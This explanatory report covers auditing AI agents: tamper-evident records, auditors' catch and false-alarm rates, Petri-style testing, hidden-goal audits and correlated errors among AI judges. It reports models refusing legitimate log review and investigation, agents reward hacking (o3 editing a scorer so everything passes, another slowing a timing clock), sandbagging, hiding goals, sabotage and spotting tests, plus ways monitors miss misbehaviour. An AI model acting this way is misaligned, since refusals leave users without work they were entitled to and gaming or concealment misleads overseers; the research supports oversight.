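The grade of records a company needs depends on whom it distrusts. A duplicate invoice with new bank details and a supplier's note that manipulates the agent both leave evidence in ordinary provider logs. An employee who rewrites the log of exceptions may leave none, because the auditor reads the edited version. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that, with only provider logs, even an auditor appointed by a regulator and using unrelated technology would find every duplicate invoice and 85.9% of the manipulative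 notes, but none of the rewritten logs.

These figures come from a model with assumed values. The zero for rewritten logs follows from the assumption that such edits leave nothing to examine, but in practice a backup or a bank statement might expose one. Still, the calculation gives reasonable grounds to think that a better auditor can't compensate for records that someone else can secretly edit.

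None of the faults in the original analysis requires grade 3. Adding a provider that fabricates records from the start, however, reduces the worst-case detection rate to zero at every lower grade. The invoice company probably has more to fear from suppliers and its own staff than from its AI provider, so grade 2 seems a sensible target, although EU law requires only automatic logs for high-risk systems, not tamper-evident ones. Every record that an audit's conclusion depends on would have to meet grade 2, because the weakest one determines the evidence grade of the whole audit. An editable spreadsheet of warehouse receipts, for example, could undo the benefit of a well-protected log.

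### Authentic but incomplete

A record can be impossible to forge and still leave out important facts. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification software that examined its records of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider excluded 82 because its software might have read them only in part. In 74 of those cases, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the software would read. A signature on such a file would be valid, but it would cover only the beginning of the page.

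The same thing could happen at the invoice company if the payment agent's software fetched only the first 100 lines of a delivery record. The log would accurately record those lines, but an oversight agent reading it might conclude that valves listed on line 140 never arrived, and hold a correct payment.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would therefore attach a statement of scope to every important record, covering whether the software finished reading the source, what larger set of material the record came from, and what the collector left out and why. Without one, an auditor could draw conclusions only about what the record contains. This rule would have barred the Hugging Face investigators from drawing conclusions about the roughly 70% of relevant activity missing from their first set of transcripts, though it would not have supplied the missing material.

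High coverage can still leave an important gap. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI's internal monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic. The missing traffic isn't a random sample, because it comes mainly from custom or local set-ups, so a low rate of misconduct in the monitored traffic is only weak evidence about the missing traffic.

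### How audits change what agents hide

Auditing may affect what evidence is left to find. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled this in an October 2026 working paper, which Market Business News describes. In their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can follow the rules, or take an unauthorised action and spend effort concealing it. More auditing deters some violations but gives the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they do.

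In a simplified model, let *b* be what the monitored agent gains from a violation, *a* the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit finds the violation, *F* the penalty and *c* what the agent gives up to hide the violation. The agent breaks the rule if *b* is greater than *adF* + *c*. Raising *a* makes violations less attractive, but it also increases how much the agent gains by reducing *d*.

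Suppose 100 agents would each gain 4 points from a violation and another 100 would each gain 10. The penalty is 40 points. An audit always finds an open violation, but an agent can give up 3 points to hide it, which cuts the chance of detection to 25%.

If the provider audits 5% of agents, an open violation carries an expected penalty of 2 points, and an agent would lose more by hiding it than it would save. All 200 agents break the rule openly, and every one of the ten audits finds a violation. If the provider audits 20%, an agent loses 8 points on average for an open violation and 5 for a hidden one, including the points it gives up to hide it. The first 100 agents now obey, while the other 100 break the rule and hide it. The 40 audits find only five violations on average. Half of the agents are still breaking the rule, but a provider that looked only at the share of audits that find a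 violation would think it had almost solved the problem.

Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not learn before acting whether the provider will audit it, and the provider must be able to set a large enough penalty. In the example, auditing 1% of agents would be enough if the penalty were 4,000 points, since even an agent that hid its violation would lose 13 points on average. But no penalty would deter an agent that could destroy all the evidence by giving up 3 points.

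Logs that the audited agent can't alter help meet the first condition. An audit agent can meet the second by choosing its sample after the payments have gone out. Staged tests are less suitable because models increasingly recognise them and adjust their behaviour, according to *Loss of Oversight*.

The penalty is harder to arrange because an AI agent doesn't pay fines. Its developer has to build the penalty into the objective it trains the agent to pursue, and a company that rents a finished model usually can't change that objective. The paper is also purely theoretical, and real agents may not weigh gains against penalties in the way it assumes. Astra's tendency to write less when it knows that someone is monitoring its reasoning is consistent with the paper's prediction about hiding, but OpenAI didn't design its tests to check the paper's model.

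Gans and Holden also consider a task that the agent cannot complete within the rules. If the agent earns credit only for finishing, and the worst consequence of cheating is losing that credit, it has nothing to lose by cheating. They discuss giving credit for stopping or for disclosing the problem. A company that judged its payment agent only by the number of invoices it cleared would create this incentive whenever a warehouse receipt went missing. Giving equal credit for setting such an invoice aside would remove much of the reason to falsify the match.

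## How does an audit agent reach a finding, and how often is it right?

Even a complete, tamper-proof record is useful only if the auditor recognises what is wrong in it. An auditor that reads traces can check real work, but only in the situations that came up. If no supplier has ever tried to trick the payment agent, the auditor can learn little from its traces about how it would respond to a trick. An auditor can create that situation by testing the agent directly.

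### How record review works

The trace of a long agent run can contain more text than a model handles well at once, so software first splits it into chunks. A model scores each chunk, often with a short reason. In large investigations, it also writes summaries, which another agent combines into an overall account. A person or a stronger model then reviews traces that score above a chosen threshold.

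METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes a simple version, which METR uses to check whether models cheated in its tests. The reviewing model receives one chunk of the run at a time, with the run's first five messages repeated in each chunk so that it can see the task. It returns a score from 0 to 10 and a reason.

Splitting a trace into chunks can hide a problem. Suppose the payment agent reads a warehouse receipt for 300 valves in the morning and pays for 400 in the afternoon. If the receipt and the payment fall into different chunks, neither looks wrong. Repeating the opening messages in each chunk doesn't help, because the receipt isn't among them.

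Splitting a trace into chunks can also multiply false alarms. Suppose the reviewing model wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and the system flags a trace whenever the model flags any of its chunks. A harmless trace of 20 chunks then has about an 18% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰), if the errors are independent. Longer harmless traces would be flagged more often simply because they have more chunks. The operator could raise the threshold for long traces, but would then miss more of those that contain a single bad step.

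Lowering the threshold for flagging a trace reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, so an auditor's accuracy takes two numbers to describe. The *catch rate* is the share of bad traces that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless traces that it flags. An auditor that flags every trace has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because its false-positive rate is 100%.

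### What happens on transcripts with known answers

Measuring either rate requires knowing which traces are bad. METR built the MALT dataset for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks, and concentrates on two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring to score well without doing the work as intended. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse than one can.

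METR found 103 cases of reward hacking that nobody had asked for, mostly by looking for odd scores and telltale words and then reading the transcripts. Natural sandbagging was much harder to find, and METR has no unprompted examples of the severe kinds. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways, and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning, so that the agent appeared to have chosen to do it. For comparison, people checked 1,014 harmless runs by hand. (Another 8,229 runs are probably harmless, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong and left them out of its accuracy figures.)

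At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that rate would produce roughly as many false alarms as its staff could look into during an evaluation.

Some of the misses were basic. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster instead slowed down the clock that the scorer used to time it. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and explained that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with any timers. The tampering code was in the transcript, with a comment describing the trick. An auditor's confident explanation therefore isn't evidence that it checked what it mentions.

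The auditors' scores were also mostly at or near 0 or 10, so moving the threshold between those extremes changes few verdicts. An operator who wants slightly fewer false alarms may find no setting that provides them.

Hall and Thompson (October 2026) reran METR's test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

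One of the easier cases shows why reward hacking is often detectable. OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solves a programming problem. It found that its code shared a library with the official scorer, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It also wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept anything. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers on this case.

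The re-run is weak evidence of a year's progress. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the figure for reward hacking at about 98% and attributes it to GPT-5, which was also METR's best auditor the year before. If the model is the same, the rise from 87% to 98% can't be due to a better one. Differences in the set-up or the choice of transcripts may explain it, and the estimates are noisy because there are so few natural examples. The 98% is therefore best treated as optimistic.

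Results on detecting sandbagging have barely changed. OpenTools gives a range of 71% to 81%, which includes METR's 78%. Sandbagging may be hard to detect because the records contain too little evidence of it. Reward hacking usually leaves traces in an agent's code, while an agent that sandbags can simply look less able than it is. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from its auditors, they found reward hacking about as well as before but did worse on sandbagging. METR expects that some sandbagging could be detected only by comparing a model's results across many tasks, not from any single transcript. UK AISI found that prompting models and reading their answers did not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from harmless ones.

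Two of the strongest models available to Hall and Thompson, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An operator can't assume that the most capable model will do the job. Operators should also mark any trace the auditor refuses to read as unread, because a pipeline that records only flags would count it as clean.

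The runs in MALT all come from test tasks, and most of the sandbagging in them is staged, so accuracy on MALT may not carry over to ordinary work. METR warns that strong results on the dataset are neither necessary nor sufficient for catching real-world misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson therefore added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken while working for real users.

### Why most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare

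In the part of MALT that people checked by hand, 1,676 of 2,690 runs show some labelled behaviour. Because such behaviour is so common there, most flags are bound to be right. If an audit agent with the same error rates monitored a company whose agents mostly behave well, a larger share of its flags would be false.

Suppose a company has 100,000 traces, of which 1% are bad, and an auditor that catches 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The auditor flags 980 of the 1,000 bad traces and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 980 of its 5,930 flags are correct, which is a *precision* of 16.5%. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 990 hours to check them all, or almost six months of full-time work.

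Precision depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is, even though the auditor stays the same:

| Share of traces that are bad | Bad traces caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 68.5% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 16.5% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The share can differ greatly from one model to another. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the start-up Gray Swan measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the auditor in the example, about 14% of flags would be real at the lowest rate and about 97% at the highest. Rates in ordinary work are probably lower than in scenarios meant to measure cheating. Still, a company that switches to an agent that cheats less should expect a larger share of its flags to be false, and its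 reviewers may wrongly conclude that the auditor has got worse.

Raising the catch rate hardly helps, because even a perfect rate would add only 20 real cases to the 980 already caught. The false-positive rate matters much more. For half the flags to be real, it would have to fall from 5% to about 1% when 1% of traces are bad, and to about 0.1% when 0.1% are bad.

A false-positive rate that low is also hard to verify. If an auditor flagged none of METR's 1,014 hand-checked harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, only about a quarter of its flags would be real in the 0.1% case. Operators who want very few false alarms need many thousands of harmless traces that someone has read. METR says that its auditors are useful where people can review some false alarms, and that they need substantial improvement where people can't.

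A second check can remove many false alarms with less effort. Suppose a second auditor reads the 5,930 flagged traces, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. People would then receive 882 real cases and about 248 false alarms, a precision of 78%, but would miss 98 more real cases. But this assumes that the second auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If an unusual but legitimate command made a harmless trace look suspicious to the first auditor, a similar auditor may well flag the trace for the same reason.

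OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's work. An auditor with the rates in the example would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of traces were bad. Whether the ratio is tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged trace. A clerk can close a false alarm in a few minutes, but an auditor whose flags automatically cancelled payments would stop three good payments for every two bad ones.

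### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

An auditor with poor precision can still give a reasonable estimate of how much misbehaviour there is overall, because an operator who knows its error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of bad traces, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of traces that the auditor flags, *q*, comes partly from bad traces and partly from harmless ones:

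*q* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of all traces. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 0.93%, and dividing that by 0.93 (the 98% true-positive rate minus 5%) gives 1%, the true share of bad traces. The formula does not identify which traces are bad, but an operator may not need to know that to decide whether an agent is safe enough to keep using.

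Hall and Thompson also think current auditors are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for finding out how common it is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluates 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset to find out how often coding agents misbehave in real use.

The correction works much better for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour. If the operator measured the 5% false-positive rate on about 1,000 harmless runs, the true rate could easily be 1.3 points higher or lower. For the company with 1% bad traces, the formula could then give anything from zero to about 2.4%. If 20% of the traces were bad, the estimate would only range from about 19% to 21%. Collecting more traces from the agent doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the estimate of the auditor's false-positive rate.

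Changes in the share of flagged traces are more reliable than the share in any single month. If the share rises from 5.93% in one month to 7.79% in the next, misbehaviour has gone up by about two percentage points. That estimate barely changes if the false-positive rate is really 4% or 6%, because an error that affects both months equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The error would not cancel out if the company had given the monitored agent a new kind of work in between, because harmless traces of that work might look more suspicious.

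People can also measure precision directly by reading a random sample of the flags. If they read 200 of the 5,930 and about 33 are real, the company can estimate that between 0.7% and 1.3% of all traces are bad, if it trusts the 98% catch rate. That is a much better estimate for about 33 hours of reading. Checking the catch rate is harder, because the auditor missed only 20 bad traces among the more than 94,000 it did not flag, and a sample of 200 unflagged traces would almost certainly contain none of them.

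### Reconstructing a whole incident

MALT tests whether an auditor can recognise a fault it already has a description of. To investigate an incident, an auditor must work out what happened and which parts matter. *How good are slop vestigators* introduces MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark for this harder task. OpenAI agents had set up a message board on an obscure German wiki, and researchers had published a report on it along with the site's records. The benchmark gives an AI model the records but not the report, and instructs it to find out what happened and why.

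The benchmark uses 38 findings from the human report, all of which were confirmed to be discoverable from the records. Each model had ten minutes, half an hour or two hours to write a report of up to 3,000 words. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, then graded how many of the 38 findings each report covered. This coverage made up 70% of the score, and the other 30% depended on how well the report's summary conveyed the overall story.

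Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 38.8% with half an hour, and did best with the full two hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it made poor choices about what to include in its report. When the designers let it write a longer report, it covered six percentage points more of the findings, the largest gain among the models they tested this way.

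Refusals were a problem here too. Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate, although it served as the grader. Opus 5 refused partway through all of its two-hour runs, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The top score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

Because the human report is the answer key, a model gets no credit for a true finding that the human investigators missed. The score also mainly measures what a report covers, so it is a poor measure of how many false claims the report contains. The designers checked the grader against their own marks for 30 findings after seeing its scores, so the close agreement they found is weaker evidence that the grader is accurate.

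Even so, the best models missed much of what people had found, even though the records were far smaller and simpler than those of the Hugging Face incident. Such models would be useful for producing a first draft of an investigation overnight, but a company that has to tell its customers what went wrong should not send them that draft.

### How direct testing works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for direct testing, and its procedure is typical. A person first writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the scenario and what to look for. The invoice company might write: "A supplier claims its bank details have changed. See whether the agent pays into the new account without checking."

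An auditor agent turns this into a scenario. It writes the payment agent's instructions, plays the supplier, and invents the results of any tool the payment agent tries to use. For example, if the payment agent looks up the supplier's file, the auditor makes up the file. When an approach doesn't work, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try another.

A separate model, the judge, then reads the transcript. It quotes the relevant passages before writing a summary and giving its scores. Anthropic found that this order led the judge to invent fewer details. Petri's judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. People read the transcripts with worrying scores and revise the seed instructions for the next round.

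In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each ran every instruction as auditor and scored every transcript as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per tested model. Some of the tested models deceived users, tried to undermine oversight or helped with harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at what Anthropic called concerning rates.

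The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. How often a model misbehaves in a test depends on how many scenarios encourage it to, so the invoice company can't use a score to predict how often its agent will misbehave at work. The judges are also somewhat inconsistent. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Anthropic also saw slight signs that some judges favour models from their own developer.

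Direct testing can also cause misbehaviour that would not otherwise have occurred. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions or pressed a model until it gave in. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as auditor, it confused itself with the model under test about 10% of the time. Unlike a mistake in reviewing records, a mistake in testing can change what the model does, so it makes sense to read the auditor's side of a transcript before blaming the model.

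Developers now regularly use Petri to assess new models. Anthropic has used it for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, is a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team and comes with more than 170 seed instructions.

### Making a test look real

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and an AI auditor gives it many clues that it is being tested. Anthropic compared messages that Petri's auditor wrote as a user with messages from real people. The auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked almost six times as many questions per message. Some scenarios also contained dates from before the tested model's training ended, so they could not be live conversations.

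Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove such clues. Another model checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back implausible ones to be rewritten, and people rewrote many of the seed instructions. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But Anthropic worked mainly from cases in which a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. It expects the changes to reduce unstated awareness too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

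In more realistic scenarios, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that they had often overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. A lower rate of misbehaviour could therefore simply mean that the test had become worse at provoking it.

The auditor could also use real material instead of inventing it. In later work, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme gave the auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. This raised its realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking, and the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The invoice company could do the same by testing its payment agent with copies of last year's invoices.

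### Can the auditor find what researchers have hidden?

Petri's pilot can't measure how much it missed, because nobody knows everything that is wrong with a commercial model. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular fault and then checking whether an auditor finds it.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced and tested three agents. The first investigates a model freely, using conversation, searches of the training data and tools that inspect the model's internal workings. It had to find a hidden goal that a model had learned to keep secret, a task Anthropic had earlier given to teams of human researchers. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many such agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

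If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. But somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and agents that run on the same model may all reach the same wrong answer.

Another of Anthropic's agents builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models that had the behaviour from models that did not. The remaining agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read its many transcripts to pick them out. The three agents' results aren't strictly comparable because they come from different tasks, but they suggest that auditors do much better when someone tells them what to look for. Anthropic also developed and tested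 its investigator on the same puzzle, which may have inflated its result.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) offer a much larger set of such puzzles. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into a model in two ways, then used two methods to train those models not to confess, which produced 56 models. Without the training against confession, some models admitted the behaviour in about half of their answers to direct questions. With the more effective method, they did so in 2% or less.

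An investigator agent then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded about 37% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. These tools use a second model to write many varied prompts, run them all and return the answers to the investigator.

Variety helps because some behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. One of the models praises everything it sees, but only if the user works at Anthropic, so an investigator that never mentions Anthropic will miss this. One tool had the model write the user's messages. The model had been trained on conversations with Anthropic employees, and in the user's role it introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher. When the investigator sent those messages back, the model gave the excessive praise.

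Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence often did not lead to a correct finding. Some tools reliably exposed the hidden behaviour when tested without an investigator, but did little to improve the investigator's results. The investigator used these tools only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. A developer that buys an audit should therefore ask how often the whole system reaches the right answer, as well as how good its tools are.

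The scoring behind the success rates is lenient, because the investigator could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right. A real operator wouldn't know which of the ten was right, and might have to investigate nine false ones. Every model in the set also has something to find, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models. Anthropic's internal version of Petri tested all five with about 700 seed instructions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

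On its own, the auditing agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always correctly flagged sabotage by the other two, but that evidence disappeared when the agent combined its notes into an overall report. The sabotage also had little effect on the average scores. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. All five models also misbehaved in other, more erratic ways, which made such a small rise even harder to notice. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

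The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues consider this a test of the basic case, and say that subtler sabotage, or a model that recognises when it is being audited, would be harder to catch.

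## Can an auditor built on the same model be independent?

An auditor is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the agent it audits. If the invoice company's payment agent and audit agent run on the same model, a supplier's note that misleads one may well mislead the other. Accountants judge independence mainly by who employs and pays the auditor. With an AI auditor, the company also has to ask what technology the auditor shares with the agent and who could have altered the auditor's evidence.

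### Control, technology and evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each of these separately, from 0 to 3. The evidence grades are the ones that run from the agent's own account to records made in attested hardware. The other two scales look like this:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent itself, or the team that runs it | The same model and version, tools and hosting |
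| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that can enforce access | No trained component, and it has its own route to the data |

If a vendor won't disclose which model its auditor runs on, the auditor can get at most 1 for technology.

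The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs on the company's own model and relies on the payment agent's own account of what it did. The audit gets 3 for control and 0 for each of the other two, so its overall grade is 0, even though the average is 1.

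In the procurement example, an agent that certifies its own work gets 0 on all three scales. If the company then has its internal audit team run a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs, control and evidence rise to 1, but technology stays at 0, and so does the overall grade. An outside firm that uses another vendor's model, fixed rules and attested records gets 2 for control and 3 for technology and evidence, so its overall grade is 2. That grade could rise if someone else paid the firm, but not through better technology.

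The rule is easy to apply but loses information, because a 2 for control isn't equivalent to a 2 for technology. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with different technology and attested records does better than an audit that gets 2 on every scale, even though the internal team's overall grade is only 1. A company comparing audits should therefore look at all three grades.

### The cost of a shared blind spot

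Suppose the payment agent misses a fault with probability *p*, and so does the auditor. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault with probability *p*². The correlation *r* measures how much their misses overlap, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. It is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds *p*², divided by the largest possible excess, *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

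P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Ghanem and Al-Bander use *p* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.44. They infer the correlation from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of AI models that judge answers. The formula then gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%, compared with 1% if the misses were unrelated.

Among 1,000 faulty invoices, the payment agent would miss 100. An unrelated auditor would catch 90 of those, while the correlated one would catch only about 50. Both auditors miss 10% of all faults, so testing each auditor alone would give them the same score. The company has to test the auditor on faults that the payment agent missed to see the difference.

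### Why a larger panel runs into a limit

Adding auditors helps less than one might expect. If *n* auditors each miss faults with probability *p*, the variance of their average result is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. For unrelated auditors the multiplier is 1. Correlated auditors therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of unrelated ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

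At *r* = 0.44, nine auditors are equivalent to about two independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.2. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/*r*, or about 2.3, however large the panel.

Adding more copies of the same model may also stop reducing the number of missed faults. If a note in an invoice misleads every copy, ten copies will miss the problem just as one would. Suppose 4.6% of faults are of this kind, and each copy independently misses 5.6% of the others. One copy then misses 10% of all faults, two copies both miss 4.9%, and three or more all miss about 4.6%. Two unrelated reviewers that each missed 10% would both miss only 1%.

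But a correlation between pairs of auditors doesn't prove that such a floor exists. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Faults might instead vary gradually in difficulty, with none that every copy misses. That assumption fits the same two numbers, but 3.2% of faults would get past all three auditors in a group of three, and 0.94% would get past all nine in a group of nine. The 4.6% is therefore the highest floor that the numbers allow. Telling the two explanations apart takes at least three auditors and a set of known faults.

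### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before AI auditors existed. One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then run them all and take a majority vote. Calculations of how much this would improve reliability assumed that the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more of the 27 failed together in 1,255 cases, about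 ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a line, several students tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The students had worked from the same specification, but Knight and Leveson did not think it caused the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

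Proponents of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one small program and concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures.

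*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 working programs written by a range of coding agents and models in several programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Many other programs had made the same geometry mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

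### How much do AI judges overlap?

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled, and judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On another task, which had fixed right answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent to two.

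The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is not near-certain proof.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items and all nine were right on 29%, which fits gradual difficulty much better than a hard floor. With Kohli's average error rate and correlation, the hard-floor model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 16% of items. A model in which items vary smoothly in difficulty predicts about 5%, and it also predicts the 29% on which all nine were right. A larger panel might therefore eventually catch most faults if the operator investigates whenever any member raises a flag, though there would also be many more false alarms.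 Nine copies of one model could still have a hard floor even if nine different models don't.

The newest models' errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models as judges, which chose the better of two answers in 400 cases with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading models in the study, errors overlapped about as much between models from different companies as between Google's own models.

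Kohli also found surprisingly little difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. Two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did two from Meta, while the average for pairs from different families was 0.39. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

These measurements make some of Ghanem and Al-Bander's conclusions look too strong. They calculate that the internal team with a same-family agent would find and report 5.9% of the missed duplicates and manipulative notes, and none of the rewritten logs or secret coordination between agents. The outside firm would find at least 77.3% of each kind of problem. None of these figures was measured. To get the 5.9%, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the payment agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of what the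 auditor finds. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and they warn readers not to quote the figures as expected detection rates.

At a miss rate of 10%, their assumption about identical models is equivalent to a correlation of 0.89. Their assumption about different versions from one family is equivalent to 0.68, well above the 0.44 that Kohli measured. Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing identical models. They trained two copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in their random seed. The copies had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

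So using the same model does increase the overlap, but perhaps by much less than Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, and switching vendors may help less than their figures suggest. However, none of these judges was auditing an agent, and a note written to manipulate one model could produce a much larger overlap than an ambiguous sentence does.

### Going easy on its own work

A model can also favour its own output. Some of this apparent favouritism comes from shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because they mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own provider.

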